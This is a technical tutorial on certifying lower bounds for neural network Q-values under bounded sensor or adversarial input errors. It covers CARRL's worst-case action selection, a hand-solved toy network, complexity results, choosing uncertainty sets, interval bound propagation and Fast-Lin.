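# Bounding neural network outputs under input uncertainty, and choosing actions by certified lower bounds on Q-values

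## What is being bounded and why exact answers are costly

A neural network that controls a machine relies on measurements, which contain errors. If those errors have a known limit, one can compute bounds on the network's outputs that hold whichever of the possible inputs is the true one. Such bounds matter most where an output leads directly to an action. For example, a robot is driving towards a goal, and its sensors place a nearby pedestrian half a metre to the left of her true position. The space ahead looks free, and the fastest route runs through it. The robot has a fraction of a second to choose an action, even if it chooses to brake.

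Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) start from nearly this scene in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An adversary has shifted the obstacle in the robot's observation, though a faulty sensor could do the same harm. Their algorithm, CARRL, has the robot take the action with the best guaranteed worst-case outcome over all the places where the obstacle could really be. They note that this differs from drawing a bigger safety circle around the obstacle, because the Q-values also reflect how the environment behaves, for instance whether the other party tends to cooperate.

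### States, actions and Q-values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A state is a list of numbers that describes the situation, such as positions, speeds and angles. An action is one entry in a fixed list of things the agent can do. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now, with later rewards counting for less:

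Q(s, a) = E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ], starting in state s with action a.

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, and E is the average over chance events. A Q-network is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimate of this quantity for each action. From here on, "Q-value" means the network's estimate, which can be wrong even when the sensors are perfect. The standard rule, called the nominal rule, is to take the action with the highest Q-value at the observed state, which is the state the agent's sensors report.

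Suppose each component of the observed state differs from its true value by at most epsilon. Then the true state lies in a box centred on the observed state, and this box is the input set. Running every state in the box through the network would give the output set, in which each point has one Q-value for each action. An action's lowest Q-value over the box is its exact worst case, Q_min.

The networks consist mostly of ReLU layers. Each ReLU layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each result z. The unit is "off" and outputs zero when z is negative. Otherwise it is "on" and outputs z.

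### A network small enough to solve by hand

One tiny Q-network will serve for all the numerical examples. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and two actions:

- h1 = ReLU(s1 + s2) and h2 = ReLU(s1 − s2)
- Q(a1) = 3 − h1 − h2
- Q(a2) = 2 + 0.25·(h1 − h2)

The sensors report s1 = 0 and s2 = 0, and each reading may be off by up to 1, so the input set is the square where both inputs range from −1 to 1. At the observed state, both ReLUs output zero and the Q-values are 3 for a1 and 2 for a2, so the nominal rule selects a1.

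To find the worst cases, we can plot the square with s1 on the horizontal axis and s2 on the vertical axis. The ReLUs switch on or off along its two diagonals, which divide it into four triangles. Within each triangle no ReLU switches, so both Q-values are linear in s1 and s2.

| Part of the square | ReLUs that are on | Q(a1) | Lowest Q(a1) | Q(a2) | Lowest Q(a2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | h1 and h2 | 3 − 2·s1 | 1 | 2 + 0.5·s2 | 1.5 |
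| Top | h1 | 3 − s1 − s2 | 1 | 2 + 0.25·(s1 + s2) | 2 |
| Bottom | h2 | 3 − s1 + s2 | 1 | 2 − 0.25·(s1 − s2) | 1.5 |
| Left | neither | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The exact worst-case value is therefore 1 for a1, which occurs all along the right-hand edge of the square, and 1.5 for a2, which occurs only at the corner s1 = 1, s2 = −1. An agent that picks the action with the highest worst-case value takes a2, whereas the nominal rule picks a different action.

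The nominal rule's choice, a1, still has the higher Q-value over about 70 percent of the square, so this doesn't mean the rule is wrong. If the sensors are right, choosing a2 gives up one point of Q-value. In exchange, a2 protects against the true state lying in the remaining 30 percent.

### The shape of the output set

The output set for the square is a triangle with corners (3, 2), (1, 2.5) and (1, 1.5), where each pair lists Q(a1) first. Of the four triangles that make up the square, the right-hand one maps onto this entire output triangle, the top and bottom ones map onto two of its edges, and the left one maps onto the single corner (3, 2).

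Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved more generally that if the input set of a ReLU layer is a union of polyhedra (flat-sided bodies), then so is its output set. The same therefore holds for the whole network.

The union in the worked network happens to be convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, but even a single layer of ReLUs can produce a non-convex output set. Suppose a better sensor shows that s1 is exactly 0, while s2 may still be off by 1. Then Q(a1) = 3 − |s2| and Q(a2) = 2 + 0.25·s2, and the output set shrinks to two line segments that meet at (3, 2) and end at (2, 2.25) and (2, 1.75). The point halfway between those two ends is (2, 2), which no state in the input set produces, so the output set is not convex.

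Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, named the output set the adversarial polytope, the term now used in the literature. The name is a little loose, since "polytope" usually suggests a convex set and they note that the set is not convex for multi-layer networks. Convexity matters because finding the lowest point of a convex polytope is a linear program, which is routine to solve even with thousands of variables. Finding the lowest point of a union of convex polytopes requires checking the pieces or finding an argument for skipping them.

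### What an exact answer costs

The number of pieces depends on the unstable ReLUs, those whose input can be negative or positive within the input set. Both ReLUs in the worked network are unstable. If the sensors had reported s1 = 3 instead of 0, with the same epsilon, then s1 + s2 and s1 − s2 would both lie between 1 and 5. Both ReLUs would stay active, and the network would be one linear formula over the entire box. The output set would then be convex, and finding its exact limits would take very little computation.

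Each unstable ReLU doubles the number of on/off combinations, so k of them allow up to 2^k. Many combinations never occur, because the conditions they place on the input contradict each other. Xiang and colleagues computed the exact output set of a randomly generated network with 3 inputs and 7 hidden layers of 7 ReLUs each. Its 49 ReLUs allow up to about 563 trillion combinations, but the output set consisted of 1,250 polyhedra. Even so, the computation took 1,238 seconds on a laptop, or 705 seconds on four processor cores. Once the output set is known as a union of polyhedra, Q_min is easy to compute by minimising the action's coordinate over each polyhedron and taking the smallest result. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes extending exact tools to this kind of optimisation.

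Doubling with each ReLU is therefore an upper limit, and the actual number of on/off patterns is often much lower. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that for freshly initialised networks the number of patterns is, on average, at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. In their experiments the count stayed near that level during training. For 49 ReLUs and 3 inputs this gives roughly 118,000, which is far closer than 2^49 to what Xiang and colleagues found. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it is of little help for a robot with twenty sensor readings.

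A cleverer method almost certainly cannot avoid the enumeration in general. Deciding whether some state in the box pushes an action's Q-value down to a given threshold or below is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that every problem with this property can be rewritten as an instance of this one. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems in reasonable time.

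Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Katz and colleagues used the offending input as the short proof that membership in NP requires, without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off setting of each ReLU. Once these settings are fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and a linear program can solve it. The problem is therefore tractable when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

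The other half of the proof shows how to encode 3-SAT, a hard problem, in a network with one hidden layer. In 3-SAT, the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true/false values to variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

1. Give each of the n variables an input x between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The input set is then a box.
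2. For each variable add the two units ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½). Their sum is the distance of x from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and at 1.
3. For each clause subtract one unit, ReLU(1 − the sum of its three terms), where a negated variable counts as 1 − x. At true/false inputs this unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

The output never exceeds n/2. It equals n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so some input reaches n/2 if and only if the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. If we negate the output and treat it as a Q-value, a method that could compute Q_min exactly and quickly for every such network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

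*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that exact bounding over convex input sets is still hard for a network only four units wide, if it is deep enough. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make the problem easy in general, even with one hidden layer, under a standard complexity assumption. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that enumerating the linear pieces is essentially the best possible general method if 3-SAT takes exponential time, as is commonly conjectured. They also proved that approximating a network's maximum to within any fixed multiplicative factor is NP-hard, so no fast method can guarantee that accuracy for every network unless P = NP.

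All of these theorems concern the worst network someone could construct. Soltanalian states that his result does not show typical trained networks to be hard, so the difficulty of checking those has to be judged from running times. The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Each has 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs, and the lowest output determines the advisory, much as Q-values determine an action. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, recall that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. Tools have improved a great deal since, and the competition now allows 116 seconds per ACAS Xu property. Exact checks can still time out on larger networks. The same report describes 60,000 exact checks on six image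 classifiers trained to be provably robust. A leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per check, ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including about one in seven of the checks on the hardest network.

A score of 95 percent is respectable when an engineer can wait a week for results, but a robot that must steer several times a second cannot wait a thousand seconds for any answer. Everett and colleagues therefore treat exact bounds as out of reach for many real-time robotics tasks.

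The usual alternative to an exact answer is an outer bound, a simpler set, typically convex, that is guaranteed to contain the whole output set. Wong and Kolter compute one through the dual of a linear program. An outer bound gives a lower limit Q_low and an upper limit Q_up for each action, and in practice the worst-case rule is to take the action with the highest Q_low. A bound is sound if it is never wrong, which for Q_low means never exceeding Q_min, and tight if it is close to the exact value. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Minus one million is a sound lower bound for both actions of the worked network, but it doesn't help an agent choose between them. Tighter bounds can still lead to the wrong choice. Bounds of 0.9 for a1 and 0.5 for a2 would both be sound, but an agent comparing them would take a1, which has the poorer worst case.

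### Checking one decision and choosing among several

Much of this machinery was developed for image classifiers, where the usual task is to verify that the decision made at the observed input holds for every input in the set. In the worked network it does not hold. If the true state is s1 = 1, s2 = 1, then a1 is worth 1 and a2 is worth 2.5. A verifier would correctly flag the choice of a1 as not robust, but this would not help the robot choose an action.

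Everett and colleagues separate robustness verification from what they call robust decision-making, which is choosing an action given the uncertainty, because control differs from classification. A classifier has a correct label to aim for, and the usual scoring treats all wrong labels alike. When a robot chooses actions, one mistake may delay it by a few seconds while another causes a collision, and each action changes the situation it faces next.

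The two tasks also require different calculations. Verifying a1 against a2 requires the lowest value of Q(a1) − Q(a2), with both Q-values taken at the same state. In the worked network that value is −1.5, at the corner just mentioned. Choosing by worst cases requires a separate lower bound for every action, and these bounds may occur at different states. The robot in Everett and colleagues' simulation chooses among eleven headings, so it needs eleven lower bounds at every step.

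## Setting the input uncertainty set

Those lower bounds hold only for states inside the input set, so a designer must choose the set before computing them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019), the first version of the CARRL work, mentions uncertainty from noisy or failing sensors and from attackers who tamper with messages on an insecure robot network. Engineers can measure ordinary noise, but they have to assume a limit on an attacker's changes and justify it, for example by arguing that a larger change would trip a plausibility check.

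### One limit per component

A single epsilon is usually enough for image classifiers because all pixels share a scale. A robot's inputs may include a position in metres and an angle in radians, so using the same epsilon for both makes little sense. Everett and colleagues therefore give each component i its own limit ε_i. If o is the observed state, the input set contains every state s with |s_i − o_i| ≤ ε_i for each component i.

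A component that the agent knows exactly gets an epsilon of zero. In the pedestrian simulation, the network's input includes the robot's goal, both agents' radii and the other agent's position and velocity, but only the other agent's two position coordinates have a non-zero epsilon. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same idea for classifiers, with each robustness query listing the features that may vary and holding the rest fixed.

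Setting a separate limit for each input can change which action the agent selects. With an epsilon of 1 for both inputs, the worst cases in the worked network were 1 for a1 and 1.5 for a2, so the worst-case rule selected a2. Suppose a better sensor lowers the limit for s1 to 0.2, while the limit for s2 stays at 1. The exact worst cases rise to 1.8 for a1 and 1.7 for a2, and the rule now selects a1. If the designer kept the limit of 1 for both inputs to be safe, the agent would still select a2 because of errors in s1 that cannot happen.

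Physical limits can shrink the set further. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep only the part of the box that lies inside the range of possible states. If a distance sensor reads 0.1 m and may be off by 0.3 m, the true distance lies between 0 and 0.4 m. Removing impossible states is always sound, because the true state is never one of them. Angles wrap around at 180°, so a reading of 179° that may be off by 5° gives two boxes, one from 174° to 180° and one from −180° to −176°.

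Most networks receive rescaled inputs, so an epsilon set in raw units must be rescaled too. If preprocessing subtracts a constant and divides by d_i, the limit at the network's input is ε_i/d_i. Venkatesh and colleagues set epsilon to 0.05 in raw units for CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, although their network takes inputs scaled to between −1 and 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set epsilon after scaling. For Atari games they used 1/255 on pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, which is one grey level. For simulated robots, whose states were normalised, they used values from 0.05 for a two-legged walker to 1.5 for a reaching arm.

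Normalising makes components comparable, and *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) relies on this to compare how vulnerable a policy is to errors in each one. But if the normalisation divides by the standard deviation in the training data, a shared epsilon of 0.075 allows each component an error of up to 7.5 percent of its standard deviation. That standard deviation depends on where the robot went during training and does not measure the accuracy of its sensors.

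### The shape of the set

Limits for the individual components still leave open whether all the errors can reach their limits together. Divide each error by its own epsilon and call the results e1, e2 and so on. The usual sets are:

- L-infinity: the largest |e_i| is at most 1, which gives a box.
- L2: the sum of the e_i² is at most 1, which gives an ellipsoid, or a ball if all the epsilons are equal.
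- L1: the sum of the |e_i| is at most 1, which gives a diamond.

A box suits sensors with a separate error limit for each input component. Lütjens and colleagues chose it because the other agent could be anywhere in a two-dimensional box around its reported position. An L2 set suits a position measurement accurate to within some distance in any direction, and an L1 set suits an attacker who must divide a fixed total perturbation among the components.

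In the worked network with an epsilon of 1, the worst case for a1 is 1 in all three sets, because they all contain the state s1 = 1, s2 = 0. The worst case for a2 is 1.5 in the box, about 1.65 in the disc and 1.75 in the diamond. It is lowest in the box because the worst state there is a corner, where both errors are at their limits, and the disc and the diamond exclude that corner.

The corners of the box get farther from its centre as the number of inputs grows. Everett and colleagues' network for the Atari game Pong takes four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, so each corner of its box is 168 epsilons from the centre. The same epsilon therefore describes very different sets in L2 and L-infinity. A designer who is unsure which shape applies can safely choose the box, because it contains the other two.

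### Centring the set on the observation

A sensor's error limit bounds the observation for a given true state, but the agent has the observation and needs to bound the true state. If the limit is simply a distance epsilon, this makes no difference, because whenever the observation is within epsilon of the true state, the true state is also within epsilon of the observation. Venkatesh and colleagues note that this step requires a symmetric neighbourhood.

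Without symmetry, the input set still has to include every state that could have produced the observation, but it may not be the same as the error set shifted to the observation. For example, if a range sensor can be off by up to 10 percent of the true distance, a reading of 10 m can come from any distance between 9.09 m and 11.11 m, so a box from 9 m to 11 m leaves out the possible distances above 11 m. In Everett and colleagues' Pong experiment, the adversary shifts the observed ball down the screen, so the agent's input set covers ball positions at or above the observed one.

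### Noise without a hard limit

Many error models, such as a Gaussian, have no maximum error, so covering every possible error would take an infinite epsilon. Everett and colleagues suggest using two standard deviations instead, taken from the sensor's datasheet, to account for the worst case with 95 percent confidence. That confidence level is right for a single component, but the bound on the Q-value is guaranteed only when every component is within its limit at once. With four independent components, that happens about 83 percent of the time.

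To keep all n errors within their limits with at least 95 percent probability, we can set each limit to hold with probability 0.95^(1/n) if the errors are independent. If they may depend on each other, we can divide the permitted 5 percent failure probability equally among the components, because the chance that at least one error exceeds its limit is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

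| Noisy components | Joint coverage at 2σ | Epsilon for 95%, independent errors | Epsilon for 95%, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 1.96σ | 1.96σ |
| 2 | 91.1% | 2.24σ | 2.24σ |
| 4 | 83.0% | 2.49σ | 2.50σ |
| 20 | 39.4% | 3.02σ | 3.02σ |

The second correction costs almost nothing extra, so there is little reason to assume independence.

The same correction is needed across time steps. If each decision independently has a 95 percent chance of being covered, the chance that all 100 are covered is 0.6 percent. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which plans a robot's movements with a learned model, divides the permitted failure probability by the number of time steps. For four components over 100 steps, this requires an epsilon of 3.84σ, about 1.5 times the single-step value. But this figure depends heavily on the Gaussian model, and real sensors often produce more large errors than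 that model predicts.

Conformal prediction avoids the need for a noise model. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, apply it to the error of a state estimator:

1. Run the system M times with extra instruments that record the true state.
2. For each run, note the largest error at any time step.
3. Sort these M numbers and take the one at rank (M + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure probability.

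With 99 runs and an α of 5 percent, this is the 95th smallest number. The error in a new run stays at or below it at every sampled time step with a probability of at least 95 percent. Because each number covers a whole run, no correction for time is needed. The result is a single radius. Dividing each component's error by a chosen scale in step 2, and recording the largest ratio, gives a box with separate epsilons instead. A 95 percent guarantee requires at least 19 runs. With fewer, the rank is higher than the number of runs and the only valid bound is infinite, which is the value *Pixels to Proofs* assigns.

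The 95 percent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that actual coverage can differ from this average when the calibration set is small. With 99 runs, it typically differs by about two percentage points.

More seriously, the guarantee requires the new run to come from the same process as the calibration runs, including the same controller. An agent that acts on worst cases behaves differently when epsilon changes, so it may visit places where its sensors are worse. Calibrating under the nominal rule and then deploying the worst-case rule would break this assumption. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) points to robust variants that allow for some shift between the two settings. The basic guarantee also does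 not cover an attacker who appears only after calibration.

### What a box describes badly

A box allows each input's error to vary independently, but the errors often share a cause. Suppose both inputs of the worked network are positions measured from the same misplaced reference point, so both are always off by the same amount. Then s1 and s2 are equal, h2 is always zero, and the worst case for a2 is 2 instead of 1.5. The box is still sound, but it includes a corner the true state can never reach. *Pixels to Proofs* instead uses ellipsoids, with shapes given by a trained model and sizes set by conformal prediction.

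Even for independent errors, a ball can be a better uncertainty set than a box. Four Gaussian components with equal σ fall inside a ball of radius 3.08σ 95 percent of the time. This ball gives a tighter bound than the 2.49σ box when an action's Q-value depends about equally on all four components, but a looser bound when it depends mainly on one of them.

The uncertainty set is harder to choose for images. When an object shifts by one pixel, pixels along its edge may change from black to white. A box that contains the shifted image must let each of those pixels independently take any value in between, and most images in such a box look nothing like a shifted object. For Pong, Everett and colleagues list the possible images instead. Shifts of up to seven pixels give eight candidates, and running the network on each gives the exact Q_min.

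A rotation has infinitely many possible angles, so they can't all be listed. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) explains that pixel values vary in a highly nonlinear way under such changes, which makes robustness to rotation much harder to verify than robustness to changes within an ordinary box or ball. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, treat the angle as the uncertain input. For each pixel, their tool Super-DeepG bounds the pixel's value with two straight lines, one below and one above, as functions of the angle. It fits the lines at a few sampled angles, then moves them apart far enough to allow for the fastest possible change between samples. The rotation becomes an extra first layer of the network, with the angle as its only input.

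A pixel box is the special case in which both lines are flat. Sloped lines certify many more images on networks without special training. For rotations of up to 10 degrees either way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Super-DeepG certified 65 percent of the test images, taking about two seconds per image. An older tool based on intervals levelled off at 23 percent, even with the range cut into pieces of 0.00002 degrees. But on a network trained for the older tool, both tools certified about 63 percent.

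An extra first layer also works for correlated errors. The designer writes the true state as the observation plus a matrix times a vector of independent errors, puts the matrix in front of the network as a linear layer, and bounds the independent errors with a box. Other changes to an image can't be described this compactly. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks that go beyond the usual limits on each pixel, and Venkatesh and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks.

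A box drawn around the latest observation also makes no use of earlier ones. If a parked car is observed at position 0 and then at 1.5, and each observation can be off by at most 1, the car must be between 0.5 and 1, an interval a quarter as wide as either box. For a moving object, the agent must first use a model of the motion to project the old set forward in time, as some of Venkatesh and colleagues' agents do.

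### When epsilon is wrong

In the worked network, a box with the same ε for both inputs gives worst-case Q-values of 3 − 2ε for a1 and 2 − 0.5ε for a2. The worst-case rule switches from a1 to a2 when ε passes two thirds. Suppose the designer sets ε to 0.5 although the errors can reach 1. The agent takes a1 with a certified value of 2, but its Q-value at the true state may be as low as 1. The calculation is correct for the chosen ε, and its output doesn't show that ε is too small.

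If epsilon is too large, the guarantee still holds but is less useful. A larger box contains more harmful states and loosens the approximations used to compute Q_low. Lütjens and colleagues add that a large box can include states far from the training data, where the Q-network is inaccurate. Even with perfect Q-values, a robot may stop or run away when every action could lead to a collision, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In the simulation by Lütjens and colleagues, a robot with a large epsilon ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal.

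An agent cannot determine epsilon from its observations because it never learns the true state, but it can detect some wrong values. If two sensors measure the same quantity and disagree by more than the sum of their limits, at least one limit is too small. If no state is consistent with successive observations, either epsilon or the motion model is wrong. Venkatesh and colleagues' agents fall back on the nominal rule in that case, though it never arose in their logged runs. Passing these checks is only weak evidence that epsilon is correct, since two sensors with the same steady bias will agree perfectly.

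Lütjens and colleagues suggested adjusting epsilon during operation to follow changing noise, but Everett and colleagues list doing this while keeping the guarantee as an open problem. Some related work avoids relying on a single value. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the strength of training attacks to the state, and *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) prepares several policies and adapts its choice among them during use. The second method's rewards fell more slowly than those of two earlier methods as random attacks grew stronger. Neither approach determines how large an agent's current error could be, which a certified bound requires.

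## Computing a first bound with intervals and linear relaxations

Once the input set is fixed, the agent needs a lower bound on every action's Q-value before its next control step. Two families of methods are fast enough. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. Linear relaxation bounds each output above and below by linear functions of the inputs. It takes more computation than IBP and usually gives tighter bounds, though in the worked network each method gives one bound that is tighter than the other's.

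### Interval bound propagation

IBP starts with one interval per input, computes an interval for each unit of the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the outputs. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds constants b, then

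- new centre = W·μ + b
- new radius = |W|·r

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The radii add up because each input may err in whichever direction pushes the unit furthest. At a ReLU we go back to the two limits, centre minus radius and centre plus radius, and apply the ReLU to each. This works because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises. The same step therefore works for other functions of this kind, such as tanh and the sigmoid. The centre-and-radius form takes two matrix multiplications per layer, where working directly with the limits takes four. In total, IBP costs about as much as running the network twice.

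In the worked network, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1.

1. The sums s1 + s2 and s1 − s2 each have centre 0 and radius 2, so they lie between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, which is centre 1 and radius 1.
3. Q(a1) = 3 − h1 − h2 has centre 1 and radius 2, so it lies between −1 and 3.
4. Q(a2) = 2 + 0.25·(h1 − h2) has centre 2 and radius 0.5, so it lies between 1.5 and 2.5.

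The limits for a2 are exact, but Q_low for a1 is −1 and the exact worst case is 1. Q(a1) could fall to −1 only if h1 and h2 were both 2. Then s1 + s2 and s1 − s2 would both be 2, which requires s1 = 2, outside the box. IBP includes this case because it stores a separate interval for each unit and ignores that the two units share their inputs. The pairs of values that s1 + s2 and s1 − s2 can take form a diamond. IBP replaces it with the square around it, which has twice the area, and a1's false worst case is at a corner of that square. The worst case for a2 needs h1 = 0 and h2 = 2, which occurs at s1 = 1, s2 = −1, so the lower bound for a2 is exact.

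IBP's bounds are loose even when the network is linear, so the ReLUs don't cause the looseness. In the earlier variation where the sensors report s1 = 3, both ReLUs stay on and the network is linear over the whole box. Q(a1) is then 3 − 2·s1, which lies between −5 and −1. IBP gives −7 to 1 because it still allows h1 and h2 to reach their maximum of 5 at the same time.

In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the excess at one layer widens the intervals at the next. Gowal and colleagues accept that IBP can be quite weak on networks in general, but they study it because a network can be trained to make the intervals tight. A later section describes this training.

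Some of the loss is easy to avoid when comparing two actions. In the worked network, subtracting the upper limit for a2 from the lower limit for a1 gives −1 − 2.5 = −3.5 as a lower bound on Q(a1) − Q(a2). Gowal and colleagues instead merge the subtraction into the last layer before computing any interval. The difference is then 1 − 1.25·h1 − 0.75·h2, and intervals of 0 to 2 for the two units give a lower bound of −3. The exact minimum is −1.5. Merging helps verify that one action beats another, but it doesn't help find a separate Q_low for each action because there is no subtraction to merge.

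### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

To keep track of shared inputs, we can write every unit as a function of the same inputs s1, s2 and so on, and let terms cancel where they should. Linear layers pose no difficulty, since a linear function of linear functions is again linear. The ReLUs do, and how to treat one depends on the limits l and u between which its input z must lie:

- If l is at least 0, the unit is on throughout the input set and its output h equals z.
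- If u is at most 0, the unit is off throughout and h equals 0.
- If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and no single linear formula gives h.

For an unstable unit, Wong and Kolter replace the equation h = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of h against z, these enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The lower two sides are the ReLU's graph, and the third is the straight line joining its ends. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph.

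Both ReLUs in the worked network have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.5·z + 1. This line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where it allows h to be as large as 1 although the true output is 0. In general, this maximum distance is −u·l/(u − l), so halving both limits halves it. If the interval does not contain zero, the relaxation is exact.

Solving a linear program, covered in the next section, gives the lowest Q-value allowed by all the triangles together. Faster methods simplify each triangle further, using only one line above the ReLU and one below it.

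### Fast-Lin

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced the method that Everett and colleagues later adapted to Q-values. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, keeps the triangle's upper line and adds a parallel lower line through the origin:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Both lines have slope u/(u − l), which is between 0 and 1. The strip between them has twice the area of the triangle, so this simplification is looser, but it lets us write each unit as a linear function of z plus an error with known limits.

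To get a lower bound on a Q-value, we replace each unit that has a positive outgoing weight with its lower line, because the unit raises the Q-value, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line, because the unit reduces it. Both replacements can only make the total smaller. For an upper bound, we swap the lines.

Both units feed into a1 with weight −1, so its lower bound uses the upper line twice:

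Q(a1) ≥ 3 − (0.5·(s1 + s2) + 1) − (0.5·(s1 − s2) + 1) = 1 − s1.

Here s2 cancels, which cannot happen with intervals. The lowest value of 1 − s1 over the box is 0, so Q_low for a1 is 0. This bound is tighter than the −1 from IBP but still below the exact value of 1.

For a2, h1 has weight 0.25 and takes its lower line, while h2 has weight −0.25 and takes its upper line:

Q(a2) ≥ 2 + 0.25·0.5·(s1 + s2) − 0.25·(0.5·(s1 − s2) + 1) = 1.75 + 0.25·s2.

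The lowest value over the box is 1.5, which is exact. The two calculations use different lines for h1, so each output has its own relaxation rather than sharing one simplified network.

The upper bounds are 3 − s1 for a1 and 2.25 + 0.25·s2 for a2. They differ from the lower bounds only in the constant because the relaxation uses parallel lines, so one set of coefficients gives both Q_low and Q_up.

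| Bound | Q_low, a1 | Q_up, a1 | Q_low, a2 | Q_up, a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| IBP | −1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Fast-Lin | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Fast-Lin's upper limit for a1 is worse than IBP's. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so Q(a1) never exceeds 3. But Fast-Lin's lower line 0.5·z falls below zero when z is negative, and at s1 = −1 the two lines together add 1 to the Q-value. IBP applies the ReLU to the limits, so its limits on the ReLU's output never fall below zero. Since both methods are sound, we can compute both and keep the better of each limit, which gives 0 to 3 for a1.

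The worst-case rule chooses a2 in all three rows, but at a smaller epsilon the choice depends on which bounds it uses. With an epsilon of 0.5 for both inputs, the exact worst cases are 2 for a1 and 1.75 for a2, so a1 is the better choice. Fast-Lin gives 1.5 for a1 and IBP gives 1, while both give the exact 1.75 for a2, so an agent using either would take a2. As epsilon grows, an agent switches from a1 to a2 at two thirds with exact bounds, at 0.4 with Fast-Lin, and at about 0.29 with IBP. Loose bounds therefore understate an action's value and also bias the choice towards actions whose Q-values are easy to bound.

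### Substituting backward through several layers

The worked network has one hidden layer, so a single substitution reaches the inputs. With more layers, the same step repeats from the output towards the input:

1. Write the Q-value as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units plus a constant.
2. Replace each unit according to its case. A unit that is on becomes z, a unit that is off disappears, and an unstable unit becomes one of its two lines, chosen by the sign of its coefficient.
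3. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier. Substitute that sum and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

Collecting terms in step 3 matters because a unit may raise the Q-value along some paths and lower it along others. These effects partly cancel, and the sign of the unit's total coefficient selects the line.

In matrix form, let A be the row of coefficients on the inputs z of one hidden layer's ReLUs, W that layer's weight matrix, and D a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the layer before it. These are 1 for a unit that is on, 0 for one that is off, and u/(u − l) for an unstable one. One step backward is then

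A ← A·W·D,

where D is the identity matrix once the step reaches the inputs. At each hidden layer, the constant of the lower bound gains A·b and loses A_r·l_r for every unstable unit r whose coefficient A_r is negative. The lost terms come from the upper lines. If no unit is unstable there are none, every slope is 0 or 1, and the result is the network's own linear formula. The bound is then exact. With s1 = 3, for example, Fast-Lin gives −5 for a1 where IBP gave −7.

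### Minimising over the input set

Backward substitution leaves a linear function, c1·s1 + c2·s2 + … + d, that is never above the Q-value anywhere in the input set. Its lowest value over the set is the certified bound Q_low, and finding it takes no search. In a box, each input can move independently by up to ε_i, and the worst it can do is to move against the sign of its coefficient, which costs ε_i·|c_i|. With o_i as the observed value of input i,

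Q_low = d + Σ c_i·o_i − Σ ε_i·|c_i|.

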